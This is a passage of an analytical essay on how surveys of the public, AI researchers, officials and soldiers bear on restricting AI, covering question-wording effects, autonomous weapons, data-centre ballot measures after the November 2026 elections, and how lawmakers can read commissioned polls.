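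The effect would probably be smaller than the one that rivals' programmes had on support for autonomous weapons, because the harm from a rival's better software is harder to picture than the direct threat from its weapons. Competition can also be an argument for regulation. In the Maryland survey, 84% of respondents found the argument about companies cutting corners convincing, and that argument included the claim that testing would strengthen confidence in American AI products.

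## How experts, officials and soldiers answer compared with the public

Comparing the public with better-informed groups helps test whether people support restrictions on AI because they know too little about it. AI researchers know what the technology can do, officials know how rules work, and soldiers know what happens in battle. If these groups want restrictions as much as the public does, ignorance is a poor explanation for the public's majority support. If they are less supportive, the difference may come from their knowledge or from the survey itself.

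To compare experts with the public fairly, researchers need to ask both groups the same questions, with the same answer options, at about the same time. They also need a clear rule for who counts as an expert, since someone who has published a machine-learning paper and a manager who speaks at a trade fair could both qualify. Even then, a difference in answers doesn't show which group is more sensitive to wording. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign several versions of a question within each group and compare how much the answers change.

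### Far apart on benefits, close on regulation

Pew's comparison meets most of these conditions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew Research Center defined experts as people in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had published or spoken at one of 21 conferences. These included NeurIPS, a leading research conference, and the AI in Finance Summit New York.

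| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit rather than harm me personally | 76% | 24% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| More worried that government will not go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far | 56% | About 60% |
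| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public are 39 points apart on AI's impact on the country but only a few points apart on regulation. At least 32% of experts both expect to benefit personally from AI and worry that regulation will not go far enough, since 76% hold the first view and 56% hold the second. Brodeur and colleagues likewise found that people's beliefs about AI could change a great deal while their support for regulation barely changed.

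Experts and the public agree less about regulation than they appear to, because they weren't asked about a specific rule. Similar shares are highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public), but 56% of the public are highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts. So an expert and a member of the public who both want the government to go further might disagree about a law to protect jobs.

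The share of women in the expert group also affects the results. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive impact on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that only about a quarter of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%. That is still more than 30 points above the public, so the small share of women explains little of the gap.

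An expert's employer matters more on some questions. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. If Pew had surveyed only university experts, their answers would have almost exactly matched the public's, while surveying only company experts would have shown a 20-point gap with the public.

### A looser definition of "expert"

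Shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the Harris Poll surveyed 2,050 American adults for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. The month before, it had surveyed 200 "tech experts", people who worked in technology, followed technology news, went to conferences and belonged to professional associations. Few of them may have known much about AI.

MITRE (2023) reports that 91% of the tech experts and 82% of the public agreed that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection". If the samples were random, the margin of error on this 9-point difference would be about 4 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

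But the tech experts agreed more than the public with all eight of MITRE's statements, whether favourable to AI or not. For example, 66% of them agreed that today's AI is safe and secure, and 89% agreed that they were concerned about deepfakes, so at least 55% agreed with both. A person can consistently hold both views, but the same pattern would appear if the experts were just more inclined than the public to agree with statements. The gap on regulation was also the smallest of the eight, so the survey is weak evidence that people in technology want regulation more than the public does, though it is good evidence that few of them reject it.

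MITRE, which commissioned the poll, also had a stake in the answers. It develops tools for testing AI, and 92% of the tech experts agreed that industry should invest more in "AI assurance measures to protect the public".

### Machine-learning researchers and autonomous weapons

Experts' optimism about AI does not extend to weapons. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. In the survey, conducted in September and October 2019, 58% strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to do such work, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

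*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also gives the resignation figure, 31% of all researchers, as 42% of those who opposed the work. This implies that about 74% of researchers opposed it strongly or somewhat.

This 74% is not fairly comparable with the 55% of Americans who opposed autonomous weapons in Carpenter's 2013 survey. The surveys were six years apart, and the researchers came from many countries. They were also judging what their colleagues should work on, while Carpenter's respondents were judging what armies should use. A researcher might think her profession should stay out of weapons work and still accept that her country will buy such weapons.

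Distrust of the armed forces may have contributed to the opposition. On a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average. The American public had averaged 1.56 on similar questions a year earlier. But distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers slightly favoured work on military logistics, which only 6% strongly opposed. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average was 0.5 for logistics, −0.3 for surveillance tools and −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons. They distinguished between lethal and other military uses, as did the people Jungherr and colleagues surveyed in nine countries.

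Researchers might also respond differently from the public to a question that mentions rival states. They gave the risks of competition between the US and China an average importance of 1.77 out of 3, the lowest of 13 issues, while the public gave it 2.52. If researchers worry less about losing a race, telling them that other countries are building autonomous weapons should change fewer of their minds. Zhang and colleagues caution that the wording may have lowered the researchers' rating, because the question asked how important it was for companies and governments to "carefully manage" the issue. Some researchers may consider the danger real but doubt that managing it this way would help.

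The survey is good evidence of what leading researchers thought in 2019. It is a poor guide to how many would resign today, because it predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the arrival of ChatGPT and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Safeguards now, regulation later

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) matches its questions more closely, though on an unusual topic, AI that can feel. The survey asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. Each respondent rated a random seven of 14 statements about what developers and governments should do and what the risks and benefits of such systems would be.

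| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 85% agree | 68% agree |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% agree | 41% agree |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree | 17% agree |
| Governments should ban it | 41% disagree | 66% disagree |
| Governments should never regulate it | 70% disagree | 78% disagree |

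Support falls among both researchers and the public as the measures get stricter. Most researchers want safeguards, but they divide almost evenly on immediate regulation, with 41% in favour and 40% against. Since 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate, many of the opponents seem to object to regulating now rather than to regulation itself. Researchers and the public would therefore appear to agree broadly in a survey that asked only about safeguards, but to disagree sharply in one that asked only about regulation.

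The public was 25 points more in favour of immediate regulation than the researchers, yet 8 points less likely to reject the last statement, that governments should never regulate. Acquiescence could explain this, because it would lead the same person to agree with both statements. So could more "don't know" answers from the public, which would lower its share of disagreement. If acquiescence is the reason, the true gap on immediate regulation is smaller than 25 points.

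Nationality may also account for part of the gap. The researchers came from several countries, including China and Israel, while the public sample was American. The statement about safeguards was also ambiguous, so some respondents may have wanted to protect people from a dangerous machine and others to protect the machine from suffering.

### Whether experts are less sensitive to wording

Knowledge may not protect people from wording effects, although Converse's and Zaller's theories both imply that someone with a settled opinion has less need to build an answer from the question. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read the chances of surviving each treatment and others read the chances of dying, which are the same facts. More people chose radiation when the figures described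 deaths, and the effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients.

Question wording also easily sways AI researchers' forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked them several times when machines will match humans. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. A random group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when this would be true of every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this point for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116.

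The forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every job were 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, also reports much later forecasts for occupations than for tasks.

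Grace and colleagues do not know why. The two sets of questions differed in other ways:

- Only researchers asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Researchers asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go.
- "Occupation" may suggest physical work more strongly than "task" does, or make people think about when employers would actually replace their staff, although both questions asked only what would be feasible.

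Because of the first two differences, the gap is not purely the effect of a word. Thinking about surgeons may have reminded researchers of difficulties they had overlooked, just as a list of concerns probably reminded Ipsos' respondents of objections to autonomous weapons.

The format of the question also affected researchers' forecasts of when machines would do every task. Half the researchers estimated the probability that this would happen by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. The other half estimated when the probability would reach certain levels, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years.

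Not every wording change has such an effect. AI Impacts asked researchers about the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control in several ways, one of which covered only the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median answer was 5% or 10% in every version. But the share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Advocates and sceptics could therefore cite different versions to show that a majority of researchers do or do not see at least a one-in-ten risk.

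Asking for percentages may raise people's estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from 2025, cites an earlier survey by that institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples may have caused much of this drop by making tiny probabilities seem normal.

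Researchers' priorities are also hard to compare over time because the surveys defined AI safety research differently. The share of researchers who wanted it to have more priority rose from 47% in 2016 to 68% in 2019. The 2016 survey described it as work to minimise the risks of AI and included long-term existential risks among its examples. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, trustworthy and responsive to their operators' intentions. This more appealing description probably explains some of the 21-point rise.

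These results show that wording affects researchers' answers, but not whether it affects them less than the public's. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues comes closest to testing this directly. It randomly assigned researchers and members of the public to one of the two forecast formats and asked when an AI with subjective experience would exist. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the dates at which the curves reached 50%. However, they reported one test for both groups combined, not a separate test for each.

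Judging by the original answers, the format may have affected the public more than researchers. Among people who gave probabilities, the median researcher put the chance by 2100 at 70% and the median member of the public put it at 60%. Among people who gave years, the median researcher expected a 90% chance by 2100, and the median member of the public expected it by 2075. The gap between the formats was therefore 20 points for researchers and at least 30 for the public. Part of this gap arises because people who gave years could not answer "never", which would have appealed more to the public. The median member of the public saw a 25% chance that such an AI would never exist, compared with 10% for the median researcher.

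These are all forecasts, and even a good researcher has little evidence to base them on. A researcher who cannot say whether automation is 20 or 90 years away may still have a firm view on whether machines should choose whom to kill. No experiment has yet given researchers and the public the same randomised versions of a policy question, such as whether they support a pause, asked with and without mention of a cost.

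AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon. That month a journal published the 2023 survey (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters every month, which should show changes of opinion sooner. Its April and May 2026 round included a question on AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

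### British MPs and American local officials

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, ran the same kind of experiment on British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Everyone read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help Estonia. Participants randomly received one of three versions of the warning: a vague one, an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons on human orders, or an explicit threat backed by a system that would launch them automatically.

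The experiment measured whether people believed the threats and would give in to them, not whether they wanted to restrict automated weapons. Explicit threats were more credible and effective than vague ones. Some inconsistent evidence also suggested that automation made explicit threats even stronger. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that a leader may hold back from a suicidal launch, while a computer will carry it out unless someone has programmed it to weigh the consequences.

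Members of the public thought accidental nuclear use was more likely when the system was automated, while MPs showed no significant difference. MPs may have more faith in military systems, or the sample may have been too small to detect an effect. The House of Commons has only 650 members, so even if all of them had taken part, only about 217 would have read each version. An effect of the same size can easily be significant in a large public sample but not in a group that small. To show that the two groups differ, a study has to test the difference between the two effects.

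The automated threat also made the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than the vague threat did. The explicit mention of nuclear weapons must account for part of this. Still, frightening people with a rival's automated weapons won't necessarily make them want arms control.

Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed US local officials in 2022 and 2023. The share who agreed that AI should be regulated rose from about 56% to 74%. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, but by 2023 a majority of Republicans agreed too. ChatGPT came out between the surveys and probably made AI seem more urgent to many officials who had hardly thought about it.

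Because of the 18-point rise, comparing the officials' answers from 2022 with a public poll from 2023 could have made officials seem out of touch with voters only because they had answered a year earlier. Local officials also would not write most AI laws or negotiate a weapons treaty, so their views are at best a rough guide to those of Congress or the State Department.

### Soldiers

In Carpenter's 2013 survey, 73% of active-duty troops opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 55% of the whole sample. The troop figure rests on very few people. The United States had about 1.4 million active-duty troops and 240 million adults, so a typical sample of 1,000 would include about six. A real gap would be surprising, since the usual argument for the weapons is that they protect soldiers.

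Without weighting, a figure of 73% requires at least 11 troops, 8 of them opposed, though YouGov's panel may have included more. For a group of 11, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 94%, so the troops could have been much less opposed to the weapons than the public or almost unanimous against them. The 73% is therefore not a reliable measure of the American military's view.

A proper survey could come out either way. An autonomous weapon could take over a soldier's most dangerous work, but it could also mistake him for the enemy. Officers might resent handing their decisions to software, or they might welcome it, because people blame a drone's operator less when the drone is more autonomous. Giving troops Horowitz's text about protecting US troops would be useful because they would be judging a risk to themselves.

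Such a survey would need several hundred soldiers for each version, and it would have to reach them without making them feel watched by their superiors. Conscripts, drone pilots and generals also have different kinds of experience, so "soldiers" needs as clear a definition as "experts" does.

### Knowledge, selection and interest

The best reason to give experts' answers more weight is that public opinion depends partly on beliefs about what machines can do. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 51% of experts but 19% of the public thought that AI would drive people better than human drivers do. Americans who read the Nigerian drone scenario without figures imagined a very error-prone machine, and an expert would probably imagine a different one. If the two groups then disagreed, the disagreement could come from their estimates of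 accuracy rather than their views on killing.

Knowing the technology helps less in predicting its future. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed them, warn that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Selection is a more serious problem, because most of the experts whom researchers contact do not reply.

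| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Number who took part | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two AI conferences | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at five AI conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| Pew, 2024 | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences, US only | 1,013 | 13% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Authors at five AI conferences and in one journal | 582 | 6% |

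A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. AI Impacts has looked for signs of such a difference. Its invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about machines smarter than humans gave the same median risk of 5% as everyone else. Worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply, but that does not explain the 5% median.

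The public surveys have the same weakness. Pew's public sample has a response rate of only 3% when people who declined to join the panel or later left it are counted. Pew can partly correct for this by weighting the sample to match the census, but it could not do the same for the experts because there is no census of AI experts.

Financial interest probably affects some answers more than others. In Pew's survey, experts at companies and experts at universities differed widely in their confidence in companies but had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate. If company experts were simply hostile to regulators, the two groups should have differed on government too. Company experts may have more confidence in companies because they know more about their employers' precautions than outsiders do, or because they are reluctant to think badly of the people who pay them.

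Many questions about restricting AI depend only partly on technical knowledge. An engineer can measure how often a targeting program mistakes a farmer for a fighter, but she can't determine from her training how few mistakes would justify letting the program choose targets. The same is true of how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of disaster. In one question of this kind, Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI has subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among AI researchers, with wide disagreement inside both groups.

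## What polls can tell lawmakers about restricting AI

Legislators are responsible for deciding how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of disaster, and American legislators will soon have to make that decision. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the law firm WilmerHale predicts in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies, that AI will top the new Congress's agenda in January. Everyone who lobbies that Congress will be able to find a poll that supports their position.

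An argument from a poll to a law has five premises:

1. The percentage reflects opinions that people really hold.
2. Those opinions concern the measure in the bill, not just AI in general.
3. The opinions would survive a public debate about the measure.
4. People care enough to act on them, for example by changing their vote.
5. Lawmakers should do what the majority wants.

People who quote a poll usually mention only the percentage. Nothing like the Martens clause requires Congress to heed the public conscience, so the last premise, that Congress should heed public opinion, needs a separate defence.

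### Opinions on AI and opinions on a bill

Americans seem to hold real opinions about AI in general. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same people twice in 2026, their answers about AI's impact on the country were nearly as consistent as their reports of how often they used AI.

Opinions on a particular bill are less trustworthy. In 1978 researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether the "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion, although no such act existed. Most AI bills are also little known. A pollster could test for this problem by asking a random half of the sample about an invented AI bill with a similar title instead. If the invented bill got as much support as the real one, respondents would be reacting to the title, or to AI in general.

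Even firm support for regulating AI may not be support for a particular bill. In October 2026, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reported that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology. But when respondents picked the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, only 33% included a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. The most popular choice, at 48%, was independent experts outside government and the industry.

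That same month, MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. A senator proposing an agency would quote the 74%, and an opponent the 33%. The results are compatible if the Harris survey asked about the agency by itself, because a person can accept an agency without ranking it among the three most trustworthy regulators. Congress cannot work out from either figure how to write the law. A legislator who wanted to follow the 48% would still have to decide who enforces the experts' advice, because independent experts cannot fine a company or block a product unless a statute gives someone that power.

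### What happens to poll majorities in a referendum

Ballot measures offer a rare chance to compare polls with how people vote after a campaign. *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (Morris, 2021) describes a study by Jonathan Robinson, Christopher Warshaw and John Sides that covers statewide measures since 1958. The researchers used national polls to estimate how many people in each state favoured a policy, adjusting for state demographics such as race and education. They then compared these estimates with the election results.

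Support in the polls was strongly correlated with support in the vote, and the polls did not systematically favour liberals or conservatives. But they overstated support for popular proposals and understated it for unpopular ones. One explanation is status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are when the choice is real. The same team later tested this idea in *AAPOR 2022 Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023), using subjects such as Medicaid expansion and marijuana. They conclude that status quo bias probably explains some but not all of the gap, and that its effect does not always go in the predicted direction. Chance could also explain some of the gap. The proposals with the highest estimated support will include some whose estimates were too high by chance, and these will seem to lose support in the vote even if nobody changes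 their mind.

Gun control is the best-known warning against relying on issue polls. National polls have found that 80% to 90% of voters favour background checks for all gun purchases. Yet when four Democratic-leaning states voted on expanded checks, Maine rejected them with 48% in favour, and Nevada passed them with just over 50%. Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* took such results as a reason to doubt issue polls. A reply in The Hill points out that the measures won in three of the four states and argues that the polls are the better guide to opinion. Both can be right, because a poll measures support for the principle, while a ballot vote measures support for a specific law after a campaign in which opponents advertise against it. The vote is more relevant to a legislator who has to pass a specific law.

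Polls can also understate support. The American Prospect (2011) compared polls on ballot measures with the vote results and found that the polls understated support for banning same-sex marriage by an average of 8.3 points. Some respondents may have hidden their views from interviewers, and others may have misunderstood what a yes vote meant.

If the 66% support for more AI regulation fell by 8 points, a clear majority would remain, but a fall like the one in Nevada would eliminate it. Which is more likely depends partly on which side status quo bias helps. It would help opponents of a new agency proposed by Congress, because the agency would be the change, and supporters of a town's ban on data centres, because the ban would keep the town as it is. It could help either side in a debate over pausing AI development, because a pause would need a new law but would also keep the technology where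 it is. Each side in a campaign would try to make voters think of the pause in the way that suits it.

### Wanting regulation and caring about it

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Navigator Research measured it by asking respondents to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on.

| Issue | Share who put it in their top five, October 2026 |
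|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 61% |
| Jobs and the economy | 44% |
| Health care | 41% |
| AI | 21% |

Of the 66% of Americans who want more regulation of AI, at most 21 points can come from people who put AI among their top five issues. The other 45% or more want regulation but don't rank AI that highly, so a politician who ignores their opinion on it may lose few of their votes. The 21% is a generous measure of how many people prioritize AI, because each person could choose five issues.

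But only 7% had chosen AI in December 2025. The share rose to 11% in August 2026 and 16% in September, and by October AI was level with crime and taxes. No other issue Navigator Research tested grew as much that year. A lawmaker who relied on the December figure would have badly underestimated how much voters cared about AI by the election.

Some who chose AI may also have had something other than safety rules in mind. When Navigator Research asked people for their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, a category that ranged from scams to threats to humanity. The economy was chosen by 35%, as were effects on society, such as fake content and students who fail to learn. A bill on catastrophic risks would address only some of these concerns.

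### Whether AI moved votes in November 2026

AI was a prominent issue in the midterms. WilmerHale notes that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and rising utility bills, which many voters blamed on data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign and called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Brown won, but so did Democrats in many states where data centres were a smaller issue.

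In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) judges that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale is less specific, listing AI as a newly prominent issue among many factors that appear to have driven the results. An NBC exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, suggests a much larger role. In that poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

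The exit poll's 56% and Navigator Research's 21% come from different kinds of question. A voter in the exit poll could call AI a major factor and say the same about inflation, health care and every other issue listed, while Navigator Research's respondents had to leave most issues out. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so someone who cared only about their electricity bill could have said yes. Voters could also call AI a major factor even if it didn't change their vote, as when a lifelong Democrat dislikes a Republican's position on AI. To find out whether AI changed votes, researchers could have interviewed the same voters before and after the campaign, or run a conjoint experiment with invented candidates whose AI policies varied at random.

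Election spending is not conclusive evidence of public support for restricting AI either. Gage reports that political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups friendlier to the industry and $44.4 million from groups opposing them. Two of the opposing groups campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost. But groups can choose to target candidates who are already struggling, and many were in this lopsided election.

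Hashim nevertheless expects strong AI legislation in 2027, including mandatory testing of the most powerful models, because the new majority has called AI a priority and members will be less afraid of the industry's money. If he is right, the election will have changed AI policy whether or not voters meant it to. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless Congress overrode his veto.

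### Data centres on the ballot

Local ballot measures test opinion more directly than polls do. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 measures on 3 November, and all but one went against data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, and all of them went against data centres. These results agree with earlier polling. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. That month, Ohio Northern University and SurveyUSA surveyed 1,650 adults and also found widespread opposition to data centres, according to The VW Independent's *ONU poll addresses data center expansion* (2026).

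Opponents of data centres won whether the proposal was to ban them or to allow them, so a tendency to say yes cannot explain both results. In Piqua and Urbana, opponents had to vote yes to a ban. In Wilmington, city leaders asked voters to rezone four parcels of land so that companies could build data centres, and opponents had to vote no. Roughly 80% of voters did so on all four, as The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reports.

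The votes are weaker evidence about the size of the majority. *Ohio Communities Rebuke Data Centers on Election Day*, published by the clean-energy group Power Clean Future Ohio, says the results validated reports that 70% of Americans oppose data centres in their communities. But by the group's own count, the 21 Ohio measures were in only 18 communities, which were not a random sample of Ohio or the country. Communities are more likely to hold a vote if a developer has proposed a project there or if opponents are well organised. Opponents would also have won nearly everywhere if typical support for restrictions had been 60% rather than 70%.

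A statewide vote would be a better test of the 71%. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that a group wants to put a constitutional amendment before Ohio's voters in 2027. Record turnout in November has made that harder, because the group needs more signatures when more people vote for governor.

These votes were about data centers, not AI safety rules. Voters told reporters they worried about water, electricity, noise, and how much land the buildings take up. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the outcomes to anger over utility costs and pollution. People who use chatbots heavily may still oppose a data center near their homes, and people who fear superintelligence may welcome one for the tax revenue. AI itself did matter to some voters, since Betz (2026),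 in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, includes the economic impact of AI development among their concerns.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 national surveys also show opinion on the two subjects moving separately. Opposition to local data centres rose sharply, while demand for more AI regulation hardly changed. A member of Congress who treated the Ohio results as a mandate for testing AI models would be using the wrong evidence, even though better evidence exists.

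The local votes could still slow AI down. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the next morning that short-term moratoria on data centres might affect about 45% of the capacity planned in the United States. Voters who wanted lower electricity bills may end up restricting AI more than many laws about AI would.

### Who paid for the poll

An organisation that commissions a poll can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, by choosing which features of a bill respondents hear about.

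Polling on California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024 shows how question wording can affect measured support. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety precautions. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians three times that summer and found 59% to 70% in support. One of its questions described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. Its question described a new state agency and small startups that might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats".

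The two sponsors' results on the same bill differed by at least 31 points. The Chamber's question was more misleading, because the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small startups could afford. But the institute's question mentioned no drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill that September, could not have learned from either poll what Californians would think after hearing both descriptions.

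Sponsors can also shape a result after the interviews by how they group the answers. *Most Pennsylvanians Want Data Center Development Paused, Strongly Regulated, or Discouraged Altogether* (Alvino Young, 2026), written for a think tank that promotes clean energy, adds up three answers to get the majority in its headline. People who want strong regulation may be happy for companies to build data centres under strict rules. An industry group could count those people as supporters and, if the total exceeded half, announce that most Pennsylvanians would allow construction.

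Before relying on a commissioned poll, a reader should ask for:

- The full questionnaire, with results for every question. The press release on human control that led with 75% left out a related question on which only 57% favoured it.
- The order in which respondents answered the questions.
- All the response options, including "not sure" and any middle position.
- The name of the sponsor and what it stands to gain.

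The professional code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research requires its members to disclose the sponsor and the exact wording of any question whose results they report. A sponsor can comply and still withhold questions that produced unfavorable results, so the full questionnaire is the most important thing to see. Sponsorship alone is no reason to dismiss a poll. Navigator Research is partisan, but it publishes its full results, and the 66% support it found for more regulation is close to the 68% that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found with a probability sample.

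### When a majority is clear about the goal but not the details

People may have no settled view on the details of a policy even when a poll passes every other test. The democratic case for acting anyway is that citizens have never had to supply the details. They can want safe food without knowing how much mercury to allow in tuna, and they elect representatives, who appoint specialists to work that out. A legislature that waited for a settled public view on how to test AI models would wait indefinitely. Meanwhile, companies would make the decisions, and most Americans have little confidence in them to do so responsibly.

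Legislatures also have a record of ignoring clear majorities. The economist John Matsusaka compared state policies with majority opinion on nine issues. States where citizens can put laws on the ballot were more likely to have the policy the majority favoured. The difference was small on divisive issues and very large where opinion was one-sided. These states may differ from the rest in other ways, but the pattern suggests that without ballot initiatives, elected politicians often fail to enact even policies with broad support. The United States has no national ballot initiatives, so voters cannot pass federal AI law themselves.

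One reason for caution is that a majority for "more regulation" may not include a majority for any particular regulation. One supporter may want labels on fake videos, another protection for jobs and a third a halt to superintelligence, and each might vote against the others' bills. Most polls also leave out the drawbacks of regulation, and the experiments on autonomous weapons show that large majorities can reverse when respondents learn something they consider important. Finally, a person who loses a job or a useful medical tool because of a rule has a stronger interest in it than someone who mildly approved of it in a poll.

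These objections are weak against safety testing, which still had 79% support in the University of Maryland's survey after five counterarguments. Lawmakers who want to require testing have about as much public support as they could expect for any policy in a divided country, though they should find out how that support changes when the question mentions a cost. The objections are much stronger against bans and pauses, where poll results depend more on which alternatives respondents can choose.

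### Checking a claim: "most Americans want AI development paused"

Several polls appear to show that most Americans support pausing AI development. Between 58% and 61% supported a six-month pause in 2023, and about two-thirds supported a pause in two surveys in 2025.

These answers probably reflect real opinions. The majority appeared in surveys by different organisations, and a short argument hardly changed it in YouGov's split test. But nobody seems to have asked the same people about a pause twice, so the best evidence that opinions are stable concerns AI's effects on the country, not a pause.

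Most Americans may be willing to accept a pause, but fewer seem to want one. Only 30% chose to stop development when the Quinnipiac University Poll also offered a slowdown. The polls on a pause also covered different things, from "some kinds of AI development" to AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, and lawmakers writing a bill would have to choose one.

It is unclear whether support would survive a campaign. Sixty percent of YouGov's respondents backed the six-month pause after reading both sides, so a loss of 8 points would still leave a narrow majority. But those respondents read only a few sentences, while opponents of a real bill would have months to warn of delayed medicines, falling share prices and continued work in Chinese laboratories. Supporters would campaign too, and could cite any accident that happened during that time.

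In October, 21% of respondents put AI among their top five issues, though some of them were surely thinking of jobs or scams. No published poll seems to have asked supporters of a pause whether they would vote against a candidate who opposed one. Until one does, politicians have little reason to fear these supporters as a voting bloc.

The polls give lawmakers a good reason to hold hearings on a pause and to take slower development seriously as a goal, since 77% of the Quinnipiac University Poll's respondents chose either slowing or stopping. To justify enacting a pause, lawmakers would also need evidence about the risks and about whether a pause would reduce them. A member of Congress could accurately say that most Americans want AI development slowed or stopped, and that most have said yes to a pause when pollsters offered no milder option.
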